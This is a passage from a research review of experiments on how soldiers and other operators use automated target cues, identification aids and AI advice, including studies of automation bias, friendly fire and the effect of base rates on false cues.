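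Boxes delayed the decision slightly. On average, soldiers decided when the figure was 25.0 metres away with boxes, 27.3 with the glow and 27.7 without cues, a difference of less than a second at the figure's pace. The researchers suggest that soldiers decided faster with the glow than with the box, but they were no faster with the glow than without cues.

The glow also had problems. Soldiers rated their frustration at about 45 out of 100 with it, compared with 36 without cues, and several complained of eye discomfort. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the low resolution of current headsets, which may have made it flicker. With the glow, soldiers reported 90 percent of the window civilians who appeared at a preset time, but only 81 percent of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure. This difference was the experiment's only hint of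 tunnelling, which the glow was meant to prevent. It was one result among many tests, so it needs repeating.

### Arrows, maps and pictures in a headset

Display design mattered much more when people had to search a room. The 56 students in the main experiment by Warden and colleagues wore a see-through headset and faced 48 objects made of toy bricks, spread over 180 degrees. Before each search they studied a picture of one object for five seconds. They then looked for it without help or with one of three displays:

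- an arrow that pointed to the object however they turned their heads
- a small overhead map with the object highlighted
- the picture of the object, which stayed in view but did not show where it was

The arrow was fastest, saving about ten seconds compared with unaided search. The map took two or three seconds longer than the arrow, presumably because people had to translate an overhead view into a direction in the room. People were slower with the picture than with no display. They still had to look through the objects, and the picture probably encouraged them to compare each candidate closely.

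Half of the students always had correct cues. For the other 28, the cue was wrong on two of the twelve trials with each display. On these trials the object they had studied was not in the room, and the arrow or map indicated a similar one that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The right answer was to select a blue block that meant "not present". Anyone who followed the cue made a commission error, but there was no real target to miss.

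When the cue was correct, students were right 89 percent of the time with the arrow and 80 percent with the picture. On the wrong trials, they were right only 13 percent of the time with the arrow, and about as seldom with the map, but 43 percent with the picture. (The paper also gives 57 percent as the picture's success rate on these trials, but that appears to be the error rate, since the analysis goes on to assume errors of about 60 percent.)

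Warden and colleagues conclude that people more readily follow a cue without checking it when the cue is more compelling. But the displays also differed in how easily people could check. Students using the arrow had to compare the marked object with their memory of a picture, while those using the picture could look back and forth between it and the object. The map required more effort than the arrow and was less like a mark in the real world, yet students did just as badly with it when it was wrong. This suggests that having no picture to check against mattered more than the arrow's realism.

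The wrong trials also differed between cue types. The arrow and map directed people to the wrong object, but the picture correctly showed the one they were supposed to find and was misleading only in that the object was absent. A fairer test would show the picture alongside the arrow. If people still accepted most of the wrong objects, the arrow's influence would be a better explanation.

Students took longer to answer when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so they did not all follow it blindly. Some also rejected correct cues. In the group whose cues were always right, students were 92 percent accurate with the arrow, but would have been 100 percent accurate if they had always followed it.

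If every trial counts equally, the arrow helped overall despite the errors. With ten correctly cued trials and two wrongly cued ones, the figures above give an overall accuracy of 76 percent for the arrow, 74 percent for the picture and 65 percent for unaided search. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the picture would become more accurate than the arrow once fewer than about 77 percent of the cues were correct. An army would also have to consider how much worse it is to shoot at the wrong object than to take another ten seconds to find the right one.

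### Paired cues

An arrow can show which way to turn, and a mark on an object can show exactly where to look. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) describes three experiments that tested whether people do better with both kinds of information at once. The searches took place on a wide desktop display, in a see-through headset and in a moving virtual-reality scene. In all three, participants looked for a routine target, which might be cued, and a less expected but more important target, which was never cued.

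Cues improved search in every experiment. Using two cues together helped most in the see-through headset, where the marked target was often outside the narrow field of view until the wearer turned.

People also followed wrong cues in these experiments, slightly more often when the cues came in pairs. They may have treated two matching cues as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same software decision and so are wrong together. The experiments also found a trend towards missing the important uncued target, which is weaker evidence than the losses Yeh and colleagues found but consistent with them.

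Warden also varied the precision of the cues, on the theory that an exact cue narrows attention to one spot while a general one spreads it over an area. If so, a precise cue should help people find the target faster when it is right but make them less likely to notice anything else. The Illinois experiments with imprecise cues had given this idea some support.

### Cues displaced from the target

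Cues can also be imprecise by accident. A headset that incorrectly measures which way the wearer is facing will draw a mark to one side of the target, even if the software has located the target perfectly. The Army's night vision laboratory measured the effect of such errors in two experiments with a simulated thermal sensor.

Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, tested 18 soldiers. Each scene showed people standing in an arc 60 degrees wide, one of them holding a rifle. Soldiers turned the sensor with hand grips, zoomed in if necessary and designated the armed person. They worked with no cue, a perfect cue, or a cue displaced by 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees. The mark above the target and a second mark on a direction ring were off by the same amount.

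*Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) reports the later experiment, which used errors of 1, 3 and 5 degrees and placed people half a metre to 20 metres apart. The analysis included 29 soldiers. The table shows average differences in search time at the longest range.

| Experiment and cue error | Seconds faster than no cue | Seconds slower than a perfect cue |
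|---|---|---|
| 2019, 1° | 30.6 | 1.0 |
| 2019, 4° | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| 2024, 1° | 18.1 | 3.1 |
| 2024, 3° | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| 2024, 5° | 12.9 | 8.4 |

In both experiments, even the most displaced cues saved time at every range. In a 2018 pilot experiment, however, soldiers given cues that were off by 4 degrees at long range performed about as they did without cues. The pilot used a narrower arc, which made unaided search easier, and a sensor that turned slowly, which made cues less useful.

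Performance was clearly worse than with a perfect cue once the cue was displaced by 3 degrees. At close range, displacement made no significant difference. An error of 3 degrees is about 5 metres at a range of 100 metres and 26 metres at 500, so more people can stand between the mark and the target at long range.

The sensor's zoom probably contributed too. In the 2024 experiment, the view was 8 degrees wide normally and 2.7 degrees when zoomed in, and soldiers needed the zoom for distant targets. A soldier who zoomed in on a cue with a 1-degree error would still have the target in view, but with a 3-degree error he would have to move the sensor to find it. Designers may therefore need to judge a cue's error against the width of the view as well as the range.

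The displaced mark often appeared above an unarmed person, which in effect put a false cue near an uncued target. Soldiers almost never accepted it. In 2019, when they designated someone within the 90-second limit, they chose the right person more than 99 percent of the time at every range. A designation counted as correct only if it fell within half a metre of the target.

The result shows that people can reject false cues easily in favourable conditions. Only one person in the scene had a rifle, which a soldier could see after zooming in. The soldiers also knew that there was always a target, and they could learn that the cue was never far from it. A false cue with no real target nearby gives no such reason to keep looking.

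The 2024 experiment provides weaker evidence about commission errors. Only 22 wrong designations were recorded in 4,350 trials, but any designation within 1.35 degrees of the target counted as correct. When the cue was off by 1 degree, a soldier who designated the unarmed person directly under it would have been counted as correct. Most of the recorded failures were searches that ran past the 60-second limit. These timeouts were most common without cues, when soldiers found only 39 percent of the targets in the most crowded scenes at long range.

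### Headsets and handheld displays

Marks in a headset let soldiers keep their eyes on the scene, whereas a handheld screen makes them look down and work out where the marked place is. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers saw cues that were 85 percent reliable, either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset helped more when the cue was right but caused more trouble when the cue marked a non-target.

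It is unclear which experiment this was. Warden and colleagues cite the 2001 article, whose cues were 75 or 100 percent reliable, but the description better fits the 2003 article by Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, which Warden's group cites elsewhere for a similar finding. Soldiers with the handheld display may have rejected more false cues because they trusted it less, or because matching the screen to the terrain made them examine the scene more carefully.

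Cockpit research found a similar trade-off for missed objects. Warden and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of aircraft head-up displays in which symbols lined up with the outside world helped pilots most with whatever the symbols marked, but made them worse at noticing unmarked events outside.

### Vision, sound and vibration

Cues can also be auditory or tactile. In *Effects of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Cues About Threat Location*, Glumm, Kehring and White (2006) compared four ways of telling 20 soldiers a target's direction. Most of the soldiers were commanders or gunners of armoured vehicles. The visual cue was a clock face with one hand. The others were a recorded voice ("5 o'clock"), a tone that seemed to come from the target's direction, and a vibration on a belt.

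The soldiers' screen showed only 10 degrees of the surroundings at a time, and each enemy soldier remained for up to 20 seconds. While searching, the soldiers also had to remember details from spoken or written battlefield reports. They hit 98 percent of the targets with cues and 64 percent without. With cues they also recalled 23 percent more of the reports.

The clock face and the voice produced the fastest first shots, on average 13 percent faster than the vibration and 26 percent faster than the directional tone. Soldiers began turning about 0.3 seconds later with the voice than with the other cues, but made up the time because the voice named the exact clock position. With the tone or the vibration, they could turn the right way at once but still be unsure how far to turn. An error of one hour on the clock is 30 degrees, three times the width of their view.

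An earlier experiment by the same team, with targets that were easier to see, had a different result. Soldiers found the targets about a second faster with the clock face or the directional tone than with the voice. The exact position presumably mattered less because they could turn roughly the right way and spot the target. The best channel may therefore depend on how hard the target is to see once the operator is facing the right way.

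Part of the benefit in 2006 came from soldiers knowing when to look. With cues, they could wait and attend to the reports instead of scanning continuously. The earlier experiment suggests that knowing when to look did little by itself to help them find targets. Soldiers found 94 percent of targets without a signal, 95 percent with a signal that gave no direction, and 100 percent with cues that gave a direction.

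Glumm and colleagues cued every target and gave only correct cues, so they could not test whether people accept false cues more readily through one sense than another. Chen and Terrence's gunnery experiments suggest that vibration cues have the drawback of leaving the operator free to look away from targets the software failed to mark.

### Ranked matches and threat estimates

Showing the software's confidence score with each mark would give the operator a reason to check some marks more carefully than others. Elliot Entin, Eileen Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1996) tested three kinds of supporting information in an experiment that See and colleagues summarise.

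Participants looked for targets among seven to ten black silhouettes in a distorted scene. The software marked suspected targets with a square, and participants could ask for more information about each one. One version gave the closest match from its set of known targets, another added a confidence rating to that match, and the last ranked the three closest matches. Both the accurate and inaccurate forms of the software marked 90 percent of the targets, but the accurate form marked 10 percent of the non-targets and the inaccurate form marked 40 percent. On average, half of the objects were targets, so about one mark in ten was false with the accurate form and three in ten with the inaccurate one.

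People did better with every version than without aid. Of these versions, the one with three ranked matches led to the best performance when the software was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate. Because See and colleagues report the order but not the size of the differences, it is hard to say how much the choice of version mattered.

Showing three matches may have made false cues more convincing. A non-target that doesn't look much like the software's first suggestion may still resemble the second or third, and someone who expects a target could take any resemblance as confirmation. Accurate software produces few false cues, so this would happen less often, and the alternatives help when a real target doesn't resemble the first suggestion. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by counting how often people accepted false cues with each version.

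Most participants said they would prefer the single match with a confidence rating when short of time. In a 1997 follow-up, Entin and Entin found that people were more accurate with this version than without aid, but took about 25 percent longer to decide. See and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the extra time calling up the supporting information.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, added threat estimates to the shoot-or-pass task. Soldiers saw a plain box around the approaching figure, a box with a bar that filled as the estimated threat rose, or a box with a row of ten dots that filled in the same way. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, especially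 when shown as dots, because many people understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage.

The analysis of 29 soldiers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Differences appeared only for figures in a pure friendly or enemy pattern. The table shows the estimated percentage of decisions that were wrong, by what the soldier decided and how far away the figure started.

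| Display | "Enemy" decisions, near | "Enemy" decisions, far | "Friendly" decisions, near | "Friendly" decisions, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10 | 18 | 34 | 38 |
| Box and bar | 10 | 39 | 27 | 39 |
| Box and dots | 5 | 33 | 28 | 37 |

With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so they were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. When the display included a threat estimate, the caution disappeared for distant figures. They interpret this change as greater trust in the software when the figure was hard to see.

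The word "trust" understates the harm of this change. Friendly and enemy figures were equally common by design, so the table implies that soldiers called roughly 10 percent of the distant friendly figures enemies with the plain box, nearly 30 percent with the dots, and nearly 40 percent with the bar. With the dots or the bar, soldiers let fewer enemies pass but decided to shoot friendly soldiers much more often.

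These numbers are very uncertain. Each soldier saw only four distant, pure-pattern figures with each display. The paper compares "enemy" with "friendly" decisions within each display, but does not directly test whether the displays differed. The published uncertainty range for the bar's 39 percent is 1 to 22 percent, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.

The soldiers' speed may explain why the estimates did not help more. The researchers awarded points and introduced a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. Soldiers answered after an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 in the 2022 experiment, and their error rate for pure patterns was 27 percent, up from 7 percent. The threat estimate became more accurate over time, so they were often deciding when it was least accurate.

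### When the form of the cue makes no difference

Bartlett and McCarley asked people to decide whether images of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, and varied how an aid expressed its judgment. The format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid. This is a serious reason to doubt that a better confidence display will make people weigh a cue correctly.

The dot task result need not conflict with the large differences between arrows, maps and pictures. The dot task had only one item to judge, so a cue could not reduce search. In a room of 48 objects, an arrow removes most of the search, while a picture leaves nearly all of it. The first shoot-or-pass experiment fits this explanation, because soldiers found the approaching figure almost immediately, and whether a box or a glow marked it had little effect on their decisions.

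But the difference between search and judgment can't explain all of the results. The students with the arrow or the map had already found the marked object when they wrongly accepted it. They misjudged a single item, and people who had a picture to compare it with did so much less often. Entin, Entin and Serfaty's participants also judged one marked object at a time when they used the ranked matches.

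These displays differed in both the information they gave and its form. An arrow gives a location, a picture gives something to check against, and three ranked matches give possibilities that a single match leaves out. Bartlett and McCarley came closer to changing only the form, by expressing an aid's judgment about the same item in different ways. Their result suggests that rewording a confidence rating or turning it into a bar will do little, but giving the operator a better way to check the target could still help. A proper test would need to use the same displays in both a search task and a single-item task, and change the form of the information without changing its content.

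## Telling friend from foe with an automatic identification

The threat bars and dots in the shoot-or-pass experiment gave soldiers a changing estimate of whether a figure was an enemy. Other aids give a plain identification, and a soldier who trusts a wrong one may shoot at his own side or let an enemy go.

Friendly fire caused 24 percent of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*. Estimates for earlier wars were 2 or 3 percent of casualties, although better reporting may explain some of the rise. The US Army responded by developing electronic aids for vehicles and foot soldiers.

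With the infantry version, a soldier points a laser on his rifle at a figure. If the figure is a friendly soldier with a working transponder on his helmet, the transponder returns a coded signal and the aid reports a friend. Without a valid signal, the aid reports "unknown", whether the figure is an enemy, a civilian, an ally without the equipment or a friend with a dead battery. The aid therefore never identifies an enemy, and its usual mistake is failing to recognise a friend.

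### Live fire with an imperfect aid

In his Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) tested a simulated aid of this kind. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run had ten enemy targets in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friendly ones in the standard US pattern. The soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

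A perfect version of the aid recognised all five friends. A "60 percent reliable" version recognised three and gave "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. Kogler's 60 percent is thus the share of friends recognised. If "unknown" counts as correct for an enemy, this version was right about 13 of the 15 targets, or 87 percent.

The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with 2 percent being close to the light at dusk. Kogler told them before each run which version of the aid they had. Their orders were to shoot every enemy on sight and to fire as few shots at friends as possible. The table shows how many of the 60 friendly targets in each condition the soldiers shot at, added up from Kogler's individual results.

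| Light through goggles | No aid | 60% reliable aid | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 (33%) | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| 10% | 22 (37%) | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| 2% | 41 (68%) | 17 (28%) | 0 |

Without the aid, soldiers shot at a third of the friends even when they could see well, and at two-thirds of them through the darkest goggles. They shot at 84 to 90 percent of the enemies whatever goggles they wore, so when they couldn't identify a figure they mostly fired anyway. That guess was often right on this range, because two-thirds of the targets were enemies.

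The imperfect aid roughly halved friendly fire, but Kogler warns that a less reliable aid may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it. Kogler suggests that in the dark, soldiers relied on the aid and shot at friends because it had labeled them "unknown".

His results do little to support this. Nobody shot at any of the 180 friends that the perfect aid recognised. The imperfect aid failed to recognise two friends in each run, and nobody shot at more than two in a run. Any friends the soldiers shot at were almost certainly ones the aid had failed to recognise.

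There were 24 unrecognised friends at each light level. From the clearest goggles to the darkest, soldiers shot at 38, 50 and 71 percent of them, compared with 33, 37 and 68 percent of friends without the aid. In total they shot at 38 of the 72 unrecognised friends, compared with about 33 expected at the unaided rates. With only twelve soldiers, that difference could easily be chance. The aid protected the friends it recognised and added little or no risk for the others.

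A small increase would also have been reasonable. On Kogler's range, the chance that a soldier was facing an enemy was 10 in 15 before using the aid and 10 in 12 after an "unknown" reply. The range had no civilians. In a real battle, with civilians and unequipped allies nearby, the same reply would be much weaker evidence of an enemy, and a soldier who had learned to treat "unknown" as "enemy" could do great harm.

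The aid did not slow the soldiers down. Using it took 1.9 seconds on average, but the first shot at an enemy came after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without. Kogler suggests that soldiers made up the time by deciding faster once they had the reply. Without an aid, they failed to shoot at 13 percent of the enemies, compared with 9 percent with the perfect aid and 12 percent with the imperfect one. These differences were not statistically significant.

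### Marks that hint at an identity

A detector that marks soldiers without labeling them friend or foe can still influence identification. If it finds enemy soldiers more easily than friendly ones, perhaps because it was trained on more pictures of them, a marked soldier is more likely to be an enemy than an unmarked one.

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested 28 soldiers in an immersive virtual environment. The soldiers had to find human figures and identify them as friendly or hostile, by day and by night, with and without a detector. Depending on the condition, the detector found hostile figures more readily, friendly ones more readily, or both equally.

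Soldiers detected more figures with the detector than without it, especially at night. They also told friend from foe better when a figure was marked than when it wasn't. A mark may help because the soldier finds the figure sooner and has longer to examine it. But the difference between marked and unmarked figures doesn't show that the detector improved identification overall, because soldiers might have identified the unmarked figures worse than they would have without it.

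The detector's bias also changed the soldiers' response criterion for marked figures, but by less than it should have. Researchers call this pattern "sluggish beta", after the symbol β for the criterion. The best value is

β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

and on the scale used earlier for the criterion, c = ln(β) / d′.

Suppose half the figures are hostile, and the detector marks 90 percent of the hostile ones and 60 percent of the friendly ones. Then 60 percent of marked figures are hostile. If both mistakes are equally bad, the optimal β is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A soldier with a d′ of 1.5 should move his criterion from 0 to −0.27, which makes him slightly readier to call a marked figure hostile. A soldier who moved it only to −0.13 would be sluggish, adjusting about half as much as he should.

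In this example, the sluggishness barely reduces accuracy. A soldier who ignored the bias would identify 77 percent of the marked figures correctly, and one who adjusted perfectly would identify 78 percent.

A stronger bias has a larger effect. If the detector marks only 30 percent of the friendly figures, three-quarters of the marked ones are hostile, and the best criterion is −0.73. Adopting it raises accuracy from 77 to about 82 percent, but the soldier now mistakes 49 percent rather than 23 percent of the marked friends for enemies. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as sparing an enemy, β returns to 1 and he should not move his criterion. A soldier who shifts his criterion less than accuracy requires may therefore be safer than one who maximises correct answers.

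Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about a known bias, and say that its effects depend on the operational setting. Both points seem right, but a soldier who knows about the bias also needs to know how to weigh mistaking a friend for an enemy against mistaking an enemy for a friend. Otherwise, knowing about the bias could make him more accurate overall but also more dangerous to his own side.

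### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

People may not work out an aid's reliability for themselves. Kogler describes a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) in which students searched pictures of military terrain for camouflaged soldiers, with an aid that was 60, 75 or 100 percent reliable. The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, even when its reliability was very low, and did not seem especially sensitive to how reliable it was.

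Two later studies of simulated combat identification suggest that information about reliability helps. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put this information on the display and found that participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately.

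As with the tank icons, a single reliability figure can mislead. Kogler told his soldiers that the imperfect aid was 60 percent reliable, but its "friend" replies were always right. A soldier who took the figure literally would have doubted those replies, though the soldiers seem to have trusted them completely. Telling the soldiers what each reply meant would have informed them better.

After each run, Kogler's soldiers rated how much they had relied on their own eyes and how much on the aid. On average, they put their reliance on their eyes at 54 percent with the clearest goggles and 18 percent with the darkest. The average was 31 percent with the perfect aid and 42 percent with the imperfect one, but that difference was not significant. Relying heavily on even an imperfect aid was sensible with the darkest goggles, because the soldiers could barely tell the targets apart without it.

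Descriptions of an aid can also affect people who have no evidence that the descriptions are true. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports an experiment with 41 participants in which a target-detection aid was presented as an expert or a novice, with different levels of confidence. Participants were more willing to comply with the aid when it was presented as a highly confident expert. This is useful if the labels match the aid's accuracy, but people will comply too readily with an overconfident aid.

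### Ships and suggestions that were right half the time

Poor advice was more helpful in experiments on ship identification. See and colleagues summarise a study by Weisgerber and Savage (1990) in which participants identified infrared images of ships from seven classes. They judged 126 images alone and 126 with software that suggested a class. The suggestions were right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, and participants could accept or reject them. Participants identified more ships with the software than without it at every level of software accuracy and every distance, and they were also more confident.

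Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) added time limits of two to eight seconds. Participants again did better with every version of the software, but the gain was significant only for the versions that were 70 and 90 percent accurate. The time limit did not affect accuracy. Even the best software saved only about 0.3 seconds compared with working alone, and the difference was not significant. Adams (1991) ran a similar study with software that was 60 or 90 percent accurate and found improvement at both levels. The largest gain came when the software was accurate and the image was badly distorted.

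The number of possible answers explains much of the contrast with the 70 percent rule. If there are two equally common answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a guess. With seven ship classes, a guess is right only 14 percent of the time, so 50 percent accuracy is far better than chance.

If the software's mistakes fall evenly on the other six classes, then for an image of any ship it suggests the right class 50 percent of the time and each wrong class about 8 percent. For a participant deciding between a frigate and a destroyer, the suggestion "frigate" is then evidence of 6 to 1 in favour of the frigate. In a two-way choice between friend and foe, advice would have to be right 86 percent of the time to give equally strong evidence. Real mistakes would probably fall on ships that look alike, which would make the advice less useful but not worthless.

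The task also limited the harm from wrong advice in other ways. The image contained one ship, which everyone could see, so wrong advice could not send participants to the wrong place or stop them from finding another target. The image could also show that the advice was wrong, for example when the suggested class had a different outline.

These averages don't show that participants resisted wrong suggestions. Someone who identifies 50 percent of ships without help and then accepts every suggestion from software that is 70 percent accurate will score 70 percent, wrong suggestions included, because the correct ones help him more often than the wrong ones mislead him. As with the falsely cued radar images, measuring the harm from wrong suggestions would require unaided results for the same pictures.

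### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on aircraft identification that separated right advice from wrong. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, selected for being 25 or younger and having attended university.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

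The analysis concentrated on five easier aircraft, which respondents could identify from their visible features. Automation bias meant changing an answer to follow the AI's wrong advice. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour one's own judgment over an algorithm's, meant not following the AI's correct advice. This is similar to rejecting a true cue in a search task.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
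| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Each percentage is a share of all the trials in its column, including those where that error was impossible. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rate of automation bias was 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

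The aversion rates are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals roughly match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Multiplying 702 people by five aircraft and by the four-ninths of trials with an AI adviser gives 1,560, and the same calculation for the cadets gives 524. If they did count all those trials, someone who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the same answer was counted as having rejected the advice.

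The cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well on the easier trials, and half of the advice was correct, about 200 of their 229 cases of "aversion" would come from people who had been right from the start, as would more than half of the public's cases. The data therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to correct advice, or that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

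The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and following it when it is wrong shows little bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which did not predict automation bias, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of ability.

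The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI and were more often studying science or engineering. They had also chosen a military career and passed a demanding selection process. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the cadets harder to mislead.

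Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as evidence for training. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the result suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A direct test would be to train some cadets and compare them with others who had not yet taken the course.

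Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign that cadets match their trust to an adviser's quality, but the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the well-tested adviser was no better than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this doesn't show that they could detect how good the advice was. A manufacturer that exaggerated the testing would presumably have misled them.

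Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they overlook a good deal of earlier work, including Setter and colleagues' experiment with Israeli radar analysts. The newer study is unusual because it recorded each person's answer before and after the advice.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

Respondents were far easier to sway in two experiments that Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. The first had 135 participants and the second had 423, according to the Houston Herald. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants then saw rapid sequences of eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds, and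 made an identification.

A robot or a computer program then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants had two chances to confirm or change their answer, and the robot added remarks such as "I hope you are right". When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized android in the room had about the same influence as one on a screen, and a humanlike virtual robot was only slightly more persuasive than plain text (68 versus 65 percent). People who thought the machine was intelligent were more likely to follow it. They were less likely to reverse a decision when they had first identified the target as a civilian.

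Accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, according to the Houston Herald. If random advice contradicts people half of the time, and they reverse right and wrong answers equally often at the reported rates, their final accuracy should be about 57 percent, higher than the reported 50 percent. The 50 percent may describe only the trials on which the machine disagreed with them, where the same calculation gives 43 to 47 percent.

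Holbrook describes the behaviour as overtrust, and any trust in random advice is too much. But the participants couldn't easily have known the advice was random, because they had seen each picture for less than a second and could not look again. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time, and assumes the machine is about as good, should consider both answers equally likely when it disagrees. People who changed their minds reported no significant gain in confidence, which is about what one would expect if they saw the choice that way.

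The chance to check the advice probably explains much of the gap between these results and the cadets'. The features of the easier aircraft were enough to identify them, whereas in the drone task people could compare the advice only with a fading memory. The students in Warden and colleagues' room search likewise accepted fewer wrong objects when they could still see the target's picture. The robot's repeated remarks also put some social pressure on participants that a box on a screen would not.

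### From one image to a whole scene

Asking people for an answer both before and after they receive advice is a good way to measure commission errors. A gunner who accepts a false cue on a wreck might have mistaken the wreck for a tank without the cue, and most search experiments can't show whether the cue caused the error. When someone correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly and then changes the answer to match wrong advice, the advice is much more likely to be the cause.

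However, the method differs from normal use, in which a cue usually appears before the operator has formed an opinion. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so their rate of automation bias could be lower than that of an operator who sees the cue first.

Single-image experiments also can't measure the omission errors that matter in search. Participants were shown each aircraft or ship and had to give an answer about it, so they couldn't stop looking too soon, neglect an unmarked part of the view or run out of time because of false cues elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design covers only commission errors. An identification aid could therefore produce good results in these experiments and still lead to serious losses in search.

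The cadets' error rates also don't carry over directly to target recognition. De Maio and Becker's camera-only system produced about twenty false cues per scan at its lax threshold. If operators accepted 8 percent of them, the cadets' rate for wrong advice, they would report one or two false targets per scan. But most false cues fall on things that look less like a target than an enemy aircraft looks like a friendly one, so the real rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, because an operator with twenty marks to check has less time for each.

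The mix of targets also differs. Two-thirds of the figures on Kogler's range were enemies, but a drone operator may search for hours without seeing one, so a larger share of the figures marked as enemies will be marked wrongly.

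## Searching imagery in which targets are rare

The share of cues that fall on real targets depends on both how common targets are and how good the software is. Suppose a system marks 90 percent of targets and 5 percent of non-targets. If half of all objects are targets, about 95 percent of its cues are correct. If 1 percent are targets, only about 15 percent are correct, although the software separates targets from other objects equally well in both cases (d′ = 2.9).

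The formula is

share of true cues = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

where p is target prevalence, h is the proportion of targets marked and f is the proportion of non-targets marked. The effect is easier to see in odds. A cue from this system multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Even odds become 18 to 1 in favour, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99.

| In 10,000 objects | 5,000 targets | 100 targets |
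|---|---|---|
| True cues | 4,500 | 90 |
| False cues | 250 | 495 |
| Uncued targets | 500 | 10 |
| Non-targets without a cue | 4,750 | 9,405 |

As targets become rarer, a cued object is less likely to be a target, and an uncued object can be ruled out with more confidence. With 5,000 targets, about one uncued object in ten is a target, compared with about one in 940 when there are 100 targets.

When targets are rare, the software's marks can far outnumber them. Early software for reading mammograms made about two marks per examination, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, so a radiologist who read 1,000 examinations had 2,000 marks to check. About five of those patients had cancer, so there were about 400 marks for each patient with cancer.

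A stricter threshold would remove most of the false cues but leave more targets uncued. If the scores for targets and non-targets follow normal curves of equal width, raising the threshold until half of the cues are true would cut the false cues in the example from 495 to about 68. The system would then mark only 68 of the 100 targets, leaving 32 uncued instead of 10.

### Why operators dismiss cues and stop looking

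Suppose an operator inspects the marked objects with a d′ of 1.5 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The formula given earlier for the best criterion in friend-or-foe decisions implies that he should accept more than 99 percent of the true cues and 88 percent of the false ones when half of all objects are targets. When 1 percent are targets, he should accept only 35 percent of the true cues and 3 percent of the false ones. With the same software and aim, his errors would be mostly commission errors when targets are common and mostly rejected true cues when they are rare.

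No navy would want an operator to reject two-thirds of the real threats. If missing a target is 5.5 times as bad as making a false report, the operator should accept 77 percent of the true cues and 23 percent of the false ones.

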